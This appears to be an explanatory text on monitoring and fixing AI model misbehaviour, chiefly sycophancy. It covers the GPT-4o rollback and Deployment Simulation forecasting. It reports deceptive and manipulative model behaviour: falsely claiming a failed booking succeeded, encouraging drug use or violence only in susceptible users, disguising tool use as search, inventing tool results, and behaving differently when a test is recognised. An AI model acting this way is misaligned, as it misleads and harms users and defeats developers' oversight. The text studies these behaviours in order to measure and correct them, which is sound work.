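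The developer can fill the test set with difficult prompts, so that the behaviour is no longer rare. If the current version confirms a false belief in 20% of its answers to them, about 80 answers from each version give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 40%. The results don't measure how often the assistant goes wrong in real use, because users send a different mixture of prompts. The developer also has to keep the test set out of the training data, or a later version may do well only because it was trained on the answers.

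An early study of ChatGPT shows how much measured changes in behaviour depend on the choice of prompts. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent identical prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of the two models behind ChatGPT. On one task, deciding whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was becoming stupider. Zou, quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

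The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, so a model that answered "prime" every time would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. It concluded that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, which would mean that the model's default guess had changed but its ability had not.

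Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a revision that AI as Normal Technology dates to 1 August. The figures above come from that revision, in which GPT-4 still did much better in March. The two results may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from a range in which more than 80% of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so most were easy to recognise. The critics had left out every number with a prime factor below 30.

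The critique also distinguishes capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive initial training run, and later fine-tuning affects whether the model uses them. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning when prompted to think step by step. In June, it did not, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the missing steps. A differently worded prompt might have restored them.

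A change in behaviour matters for oversight even if the capability is intact, because behaviour determines the answers users get. But the developer needs to know whether the capability has changed too before choosing a remedy. The running example could have a similar problem to the all-prime test. If every prompt in the fixed set contains a false belief, a version that contradicts everybody will get a perfect score, so the set also needs true statements that the assistant should accept.

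### When users talk about different things

Suppose that technical conversations have a rate of 0.02% and personal ones a rate of 0.4%. If 10% of conversations are personal, the overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.4% = 0.058%

If the personal share rises to 20% and the model stays the same, the overall rate becomes:

0.8 × 0.02% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 0.096%

The number of bad conversations per million rises from 580 to 960, although the assistant is no more likely to go wrong in either kind of conversation. At the same two rates, a rise in the share of personal conversations from 21% to 29% would account for the whole increase from 1,000 to 1,300.

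To remove this effect, the developer measures the rate within each topic in the new month, then combines those rates using the old month's shares. In the first example, this gives 0.058% again. Reweighting can also reveal a problem that the overall rate doesn't show. If both topics' rates rose by half, to 0.03% and 0.6%, while personal conversations fell from 20% to 10%, the overall rate would drop from 0.096% to 0.087%. With the old shares, it would rise to 0.144%.

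Reweighting corrects only for differences that the categories capture. A "personal" category could cover both dinner plans and divorces, and a shift in conversations from one to the other would look like a change in the model. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer conversations in each.

A new model can also change the mix of conversations, for instance if people start confiding in it because it sounds more sympathetic. The developer then needs both the reweighted rate, which measures how the model handles a given kind of conversation, and the raw total, which counts the conversations that go wrong.

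### When the rubric or the judge changes

Version numbers and relabelling deal with changes to the rubric. If the same month's sample has 1,000 bad conversations under the old wording and 1,300 under the new one, the difference comes entirely from the wording.

The judge needs a similar test whenever the developer replaces it. Suppose the old judge flagged 1,089 conversations in a stored set of 100,000, and the new one flags 1,300 in the same set. The 19% increase comes from the change of judge, not from any change in the assistant or its users. People should label some of the conversations on which the two judges disagree, because the new judge may be catching real cases that the old one missed.

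A judge can also change without the developer replacing it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 changed considerably within three months, and a developer that rents its judge from another company may not hear about an update. Rescoring the stored set every month would reveal such a change.

An unchanged judge can make different mistakes on a new model's answers, as Fiedler found when comparing two models. Rescoring would not reveal this, so people have to label some of the new answers. Rescoring also requires the developer to store conversations, which conflicts with deleting them to protect users. The developer could keep only conversations from users who agreed, or write artificial ones, but the set might then lack some kinds of conversation, and rescoring would miss changes in how the judge scores them.

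### Telling a change from chance

The rise from 1,000 to 1,300 may not need any of these explanations, because it could be chance. Suppose people label a random sample of conversations in each of two months and make no mistakes. A standard formula gives the number they need each month:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two months. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%:

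n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

On average, reviewers would find between 23 and 24 bad conversations in the first month and 47 in the second. They would spend about 1,175 hours reading each month. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.13% would take about 200,000 conversations a month, because the number needed grows rapidly as the difference shrinks.

Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately requires far fewer labels. The 5,500 labels that gave a margin of ±380 earlier would detect a doubling about as reliably as 23,500 labels on randomly sampled conversations. They would still miss most rises from 1,000 to 1,300, because the margin on the difference between the two estimates would be nearly ±600.

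A developer that tests for a change every week will get false alarms. If the assistant never changes and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a year of independent tests produces 2.6 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). Tracking ten topics separately would raise the average to 26 a year.

The developer could require stronger evidence for an alarm, lowering the weekly chance of a false one to about 0.1% and keeping the chance of having any in a year near 5%. Detecting a doubling would then take about 51,000 conversations a week. The developer could instead use fewer conversations by drawing a fresh sample after an alarm and looking for a cause only if that sample also shows a rise.

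A developer who compares each week only with the one before can miss gradual change. A rate that grows by 2% a week doubles in about 35 weeks, but no single weekly increase would be large enough to notice. The developer should therefore also compare each new estimate with one from a fixed starting period.

### The disempowerment study

Sharma and colleagues presented a study of Claude at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It includes a detailed measurement of one week and a trend over about a year, which is much harder to interpret.

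The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs above conservation. It could also write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

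A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly graded the potential for disempowerment. Besides reality distortion, they looked for value judgment distortion, where users leave moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether the user is a good person, and action distortion, where users have it make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

A small model screened 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and sent 110,233 of them, about 7%, to Claude Opus 4.5 for grading. The table gives approximate rates for all 1.5 million conversations, and some of these rates come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

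| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the most common kind at the moderate level and the least common at the severe level. This may be partly because a severe case, by definition, requires someone to hand over many decisions in different areas of life, and a single conversation rarely covers that many.

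After relationships and lifestyle, with its combined rate of about 8% for moderate and severe cases, the topics with the highest rates were healthcare and wellness and society and culture, at about 5% each. (A chart in Anthropic's summary shows slightly higher rates for all three, between 5.6% and 9.5%.)

Sharma and colleagues also graded four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance on it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. Distortion potential was generally more common where these factors were stronger.

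The check against human labels was small. One person graded 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, making 350 grades. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly always within one grade of the person, but it gave exactly the same grade only 74% of the time. The researchers deliberately included many conversations that an earlier classifier had labelled severe. This helps to test the grading of serious cases, but it provides little evidence of how often Claude would mistakenly grade an ordinary conversation as severe.

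Those mistakes matter most for a rare behaviour. The severe rate for reality distortion corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screen. If Claude wrongly graded 1 in 100 of the screened conversations as severe, mistakes could account for the whole figure, and 50 labelled conversations are too few to rule out that error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

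In 0.048% of conversations, Claude found signs that the user had already adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, it found signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written for them and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message won't return to the same conversation to mention it.

### A rising trend without a clear cause

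One week of conversations can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Sharma and colleagues therefore tracked changes over time in a separate set of 563,612 conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. The rise they found came mostly after May 2025, and the monthly share of conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential stayed below 10%. These percentages aren't comparable with those from the December week, because people choose which conversations to rate and may pick unusually good or bad ones.

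The researchers used the same rubric and judge for every month, so a change in either can't explain the rise. Users' topics shifted towards those with the highest rates, but rates also rose within those topics, so the shift can't explain the whole increase.

Changes in who leaves ratings are harder to rule out. Signs of vulnerability rose more than any other amplifying factor. Perhaps users became more willing to discuss their difficulties, or more vulnerable people began to leave ratings. The researchers also suggest that fewer people complained about simple failures as Claude improved, so distortion made up a larger share of the remaining ratings.

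The published monthly figures allow a rough estimate of this last effect. Thumbs-down ratings fell from about 26% of the total in late 2024 to 16% in October 2025. If this happened only because people stopped complaining about failures unrelated to distortion, the share of every other kind of conversation would have risen by about 13%, which is too little to produce a sharp increase on its own.

The model may also have changed. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but continued gradually over several months. Sycophantic agreement was the most common source of reality distortion, yet Anthropic says that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next. If both trends are real, the increase may come mostly from changes in how people use Claude, or from distortion that doesn't involve sycophancy. Sending the same prompts to the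 older and newer models would help separate these explanations.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, could still have contributed to the measured differences between models if it grades newer models' answers more harshly or more leniently than older models' answers, even with identical instructions. The 50 conversations with human labels are too few to test this for each model.

### What single conversations leave out

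Even a perfect count of bad conversations would leave out what happens to the people who have them. A total of 1,000 a week could mean that 1,000 people each have one or that 20 people each have 50, and those 20 are in much more danger of building their lives around something false. The count could also miss someone who asks an assistant for a little advice every day and, over a year, stops asking their friends, because a judge could correctly grade each of those conversations as mild.

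The disempowerment study examined conversations one at a time, and Anthropic says its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges. The company suggests studying users over time. Researchers would have to link each person's conversations, which is more intrusive than reading each one separately. They would also have to ask people about things the transcripts don't record, such as how often they see their friends.

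Users' own ratings are a poor substitute. In the feedback data, people gave fewer thumbs-up than average to conversations that showed signs they had done something they regretted, but more than average to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

### Following the same people

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed users in two linked studies. In the first, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers spent three months tracking about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of the assistant. AI classifiers checked conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. The researchers stored only the resulting labels, linked to internal account identifiers, and nobody read the conversations.

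Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, while a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. An average over all users would have hidden this group. Very heavy use was also associated with signs of emotional dependence.

Phang and colleagues chose heavy users in a way that makes changes over time hard to interpret. They included people who were among the top 1,000 users of voice mode on a particular day. Someone picked on a day of unusually heavy use will probably use ChatGPT less later, whatever effect it has on them. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 heavy and ordinary users through a pop-up on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones.

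Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so following heavy users can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and topic (daily personal topics, daily impersonal topics or a free choice).

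Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or harmful use. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the study had no group without a chatbot.

Differences between the nine combinations were mostly small. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. These advantages faded with heavier use. Participants who received personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot.

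People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This doesn't prove that longer use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to spend beyond the minimum. The same problem affects the comparison between voice and text. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people who typed averaged 4.4, so those who spent equal time may have differed in other ways. Average use across the trial was only 5.3 minutes a day, so most of the evidence concerns people who did little more than the researchers asked.

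Users' own choices can greatly distort a difference between products, as the two studies show together. In a preliminary analysis of nearly 400,000 real conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of the emotional cues they looked for were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, Fang and colleagues found the most emotional content in text. People who choose to speak to ChatGPT probably want a different kind of conversation. The comparison isn't exact, because the trial used specially instructed voices and counted individual messages instead of whole conversations.

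Newer trials have addressed some of these weaknesses. The three-week experiment on sycophancy by Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, included a group without an AI. Sharma and colleagues cite two further randomised trials from 2025, one by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues and one by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues. Neither found that sustained use of AI clearly improved people's long-term well-being.

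The developer of the invented assistant could follow a panel of its own users who agree to regular surveys and to human review. Suppose 5,000 people each have four conversations a week, and 1 in 1,000 conversations is bad. The panel would have about 260 bad conversations in three months. If these were spread at random, probably nobody would have three or more. Finding ten people who did would suggest that some users keep running into the problem. The developer would also have to contact people who left the panel, because people the assistant had harmed might be among the first to stop answering.

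## Changing the model and testing the change

If the user panel and the weekly counts both suggest that the assistant confirms too many false beliefs, the developer can rewrite the instructions that accompany every conversation, train the model on different examples, or change what its training rewards. It can also change the product around the model, for instance by withdrawing a feature or restoring an older version.

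### Four ways to change an assistant

| Route | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to every conversation | Hours | The tendency stays in the model and may return where the wording does not cover it |
| Product rules, such as withdrawing a setting or restoring an old version | About a day | Users also lose the improvements, and the cause may survive in training |
| Training data | A new round of training and testing | The model may learn too broad a lesson, such as contradicting everyone |
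| Reward signal | A new round of training, often for the next model | The change affects every topic at once and interacts with other rewards |

OpenAI used all four to address its models' strange habit of mentioning goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the company and some users noticed a jump in goblin references after the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, especially among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare training answers that contained such references with answers that did not. One reward signal turned out to favour answers that mentioned goblins, and the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy setting.

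OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Staff who tested it in Codex saw the habit again and added an instruction to suppress it. A developer that finds a fault in its reward signal may therefore have to rely on instructions for a model that is already in training.

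The developer in the running example could add an instruction today, such as "correct false claims before answering". It would apply to all 1 million conversations, including those where the user is right, so it needs testing as much as a retrained model does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much more serious failure began with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

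OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

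Suppose, for example, that a correction scores 1 point higher than an agreeable answer on the main signal, while the agreeable answer scores 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the correction leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the agreeable answer leads by 0.2 points, so training now favours it even though neither signal has changed.

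Before release, the update did well in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that informed the launch measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and chose to launch.

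The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paying users (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, 2025).

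OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgment. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

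### How approval from many users outweighed a few experts

An A/B test with 50,000 ratings of each version measures the difference in approval with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. A handful of uneasy testers can offer no such figure. Adding users, however, only gives a more precise measure of whether people like the new version. Here the test correctly found that they did, but that result could not settle whether the model was safe to release.

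OpenAI had just added users' thumbs ratings to the reward, and its A/B tests count those ratings too. If users rate agreement highly, a model that has learned to agree will do well in both training and testing. The offline tests did not depend on users' approval, but only the expert testers gave any sign of a problem.

Whenever testers object to a new version, the developer could require a specific test rather than let them stop the launch, because people also feel uneasy about harmless changes. If testers say the new version "agrees too easily", a colleague can write 200 prompts that contain false beliefs and send them to both versions. If the old version confirms 10% of the beliefs and the new one 20%, a test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewers could read all 400 answers in about 20 hours.

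### Why training on approval can increase sycophancy

Reviewers need not prefer flattery in general for training to produce it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers make up a larger share of a model's high-scoring answers than of all its answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's preferences.)

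Suppose that when users state a false belief, 10% of the model's answers agree and 90% correct them, and that 30% of the agreeing answers get a top score but only 15% of the corrections do. Out of 1,000 answers, 30 top-scoring ones agree and 135 correct the user. Most of the top-scoring answers are still corrections, so someone who looks through them may see nothing wrong. But 18% of them agree with the user, compared with 10% of all answers. If training makes the model imitate its top-scoring answers, the odds of agreement double in each round, and the share of answers that agree rises from 10% to 18%, 31% and then 47%.

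The ratings may become less representative as this happens. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' own accounts, describes people who noticed the flattery, stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. Another user wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." If the people who dislike flattery stop discussing personal matters with the assistant, those who remain will supply most of the ratings of such conversations.

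The timing of feedback makes the problem worse. In its first statement on GPT-4o, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how an answer felt when the user read it. Someone who quits a job on the assistant's encouragement may rate the advice highly that evening and a month later regret taking it.

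### Models that treat susceptible users differently

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on ratings from simulated users could learn to behave harmfully only with the users who would reward it, which may be worse than flattering everybody.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more answers like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down, then had it talk to the simulated users again. They tested four settings: therapy-style conversations, help with bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

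When every simulated user gave ratings the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the booking tool always failed, but the user could not see the error. Admitting the failure tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

Not everyone in a therapy-style conversation would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided these users into two groups. Most had backgrounds that suggested independence, and they rewarded sound advice. The others had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for supporting desires such as taking drugs or using violence. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate answers. It still did so when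 the backgrounds did not explicitly call anyone gullible.

In a simplified example, 98 of 100 users approve of sound advice and the other 2 approve of harmful encouragement. A model that treats everyone the same pleases at most 98 of them, while a model that can distinguish the two groups can please all 100, so training on approval favours learning to distinguish them.

An average over all users would hide most of this harm, and a standard test without cues about the user could miss it completely. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model from the 2% experiment scored no worse than the original.

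Two attempted remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, but this barely reduced the harm in therapy-style conversations. It improved scores on the public tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. The researchers also had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which reduced harm in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming false successes but began discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. These answers were harder for the judge to recognise as harmful.

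Nobody knows how often real users would give such ratings. The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some scenarios were unrealistic. An experiment with real users would require exposing vulnerable people to harmful advice. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small by current standards. However, the targeting needed only a small minority of users to give such ratings, and in Anthropic's feedback data, real people gave more thumbs-up than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

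Paid reviewers offer some protection because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can exploit weaknesses that most reviewers share but cannot adapt to a particular reviewer's loneliness. A user's conversation gives the model a lot of information about that user, and a memory feature adds more. OpenAI said memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

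The developer can look for targeting by writing its test prompts in pairs. In both prompts the user says that antibiotics cure flu, but in one the user also says that the assistant is the only one they trust. If the model agrees with that user and corrects the other, it is targeting, which neither prompt would reveal alone. The developer should also have people read conversations from the training. Williams and colleagues point out that other prompts may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour, and only the developer has access to the training conversations.

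### Delayed feedback, and the case for listening to users

One possible remedy is delayed feedback, in which the developer asks users for a rating days or weeks later. This helps only if the consequences reach users and they recognise the cause. It would work well for the false booking, because the traveller would find out that there was no ticket, but badly for the false belief about flu. Most people recover from flu without treatment, so a user who took antibiotics would probably feel better a week later and thank the assistant.

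Williams and colleagues did not test delayed feedback, but they cite concerns that training a model on later outcomes could make manipulation worse by giving the model more time to influence the person who rates it. Their exploratory runs with longer conversations did not show much more harm, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence. Another proposed remedy, for Community Notes, is to reward only answers that opposing groups would approve of. This would discourage partisan flattery, but it could still reward answers that tell people on both sides they are right.

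Developers still have good reasons to collect user feedback. It costs them almost nothing and covers uses that no tester would think of. Users also know whether an answer solved their problem, and their ratings can help a developer fit answers to individual needs. Williams and colleagues add a commercial reason, which is that satisfied people use a product more. OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback also helped the company recognise the GPT-4o problem within two days.

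A misguided thumbs-down is more dangerous when it feeds directly into the reward and helps shape the next model than when it sends a conversation to a reviewer and wastes three minutes. A cautious developer could use negative ratings to find conversations worth checking, and let ratings affect training only on questions where users are good judges, such as whether code ran.

### Making sure the fix does not go too far

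Training an assistant not to confirm false beliefs can also make it dispute true ones. Suppose users of the invented assistant state a false belief in 5,000 conversations a week and a true one in 200,000. Before retraining, the assistant confirms 1,000 of the false beliefs and disputes 200 of the true ones. After retraining, it confirms 500 false beliefs and disputes 1,000 true ones. The rate at which it confirms false beliefs has halved, but total errors have risen from 1,200 to 1,500 a week.

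The same problem arises when users object to an answer. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a user then challenges every answer. If the model changes 8 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 10 wrong ones, it ends with 82 correct. A fix that stopped it from ever changing an answer would prevent the 8 new errors but also the 10 corrections, leaving it with 80.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model has no room to finish reasoning, its tendencies to cave in and to correct itself are hard to separate, and suppressing one also suppresses the other. When the model can reason at length, the two can be separated, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. The study recommends that tests for sycophancy allow full replies and report how often the model rightly corrects itself as well as how often it caves in. Based on preliminary experiments on open models,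 *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise warns that reducing users' influence can make a model less reliable if the model also stops responding to good arguments.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

These tests can show whether a fix works on selected prompts, but not how often the new model will go wrong with real users. Anthropic's replay of conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic has the same limitation, because Anthropic deliberately selected difficult cases. A team at OpenAI, including Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who had led the study of simulated users, developed a method for forecasting the overall rate of such failures. OpenAI announced the method, which it calls Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

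The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying information. The team then deletes everything after one of the user's messages in each conversation and has the new model write the next reply. AI judges search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and count the kinds already on a list. The team uses these counts to forecast how often each kind will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the same judges examine real conversations with it, so the team can check how accurate the forecast was.

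*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports tests on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The judges tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger, as these selected results for GPT-5.4 show.

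| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of the first behaviour tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. For the second and third behaviours, which are closer to the running example, the simulation predicted that the rates would fall, but they rose. None of the 20 categories covers ordinary agreement with a mistaken user.

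Calculator hacking means using a web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search found it when the team later simulated that release. This was the method's most encouraging result, because OpenAI could have learned of a new problem before any user encountered it. But this was one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers regard it as only limited evidence that the automated search would find others. Calculator hacking also produced the method's largest error for GPT-5.4, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

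### How much better the forecasts are

The team compared its forecasts with those from an older kind of test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

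Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours and a worse one for 9. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially. These cases matter most, but a developer learns which ones they are only after release, so it has no sure way of knowing beforehand whether to trust the simulation or GPT-5.2's rates.

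The history of the forecasts is also a reason for some caution. The team's first set, filed before GPT-5.4 came out, did not beat either rival by a statistically significant margin. The team then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. These clearly beat the difficult prompts. The team later found a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it made the win much less clear, raising the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047.

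Most of the largest errors came from running the model differently in the simulation than in ChatGPT. The researchers found this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates but did not. They calculate that in a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main difference.

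Realistic testing is harder when the model uses tools. A web page may have changed since the original conversation, and an untested model with access to live systems could do damage. OpenAI ran a trial on 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions in which another model imitated the tools. With no extra information, the imitation fooled an AI judge 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the relevant code, past tool results and read-only connections, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell real sessions from simulated ones.

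The simulated conversations have an important advantage over traditional tests, which models often identify as tests and may answer differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional tests.

### Trying the method with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations. The OpenAI team therefore repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts from the public data correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

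*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 replies from one that occurs in 1 in 100,000, but not to show whether a fix has halved a behaviour's rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat's mostly short conversations.

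Outsiders also usually cannot see the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Hiding this reasoning from the judge increased the average error only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 across the misalignment categories, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. However, the judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured answers from models trained to similar rules.

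### What a simulation leaves out

The simulation stops after one new reply, so it leaves out how the user would have responded. A flattered user might reveal more or ask for something riskier, and the next answer might be worse. Simulating more turns requires a model to play the user as well, and it brought no clear improvement in the team's early trials. The earlier part of each conversation also contains the old model's answers, so if the old model corrected people early on, the new one benefits from those corrections.

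Old conversations cannot contain uses that only the new model makes possible. If the developer adds a voice mode and people begin confiding in it, last month's typed conversations will be a poor guide. Using the most recent conversations may help but does not remove the problem. The OpenAI study covered only people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

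OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Confirming false beliefs is much more common. If the invented assistant gives five replies per conversation and confirms a false belief in one reply every thousand conversations, the rate is 1 in 5,000 replies. A simulation of 500,000 replies would contain about 100 such replies.

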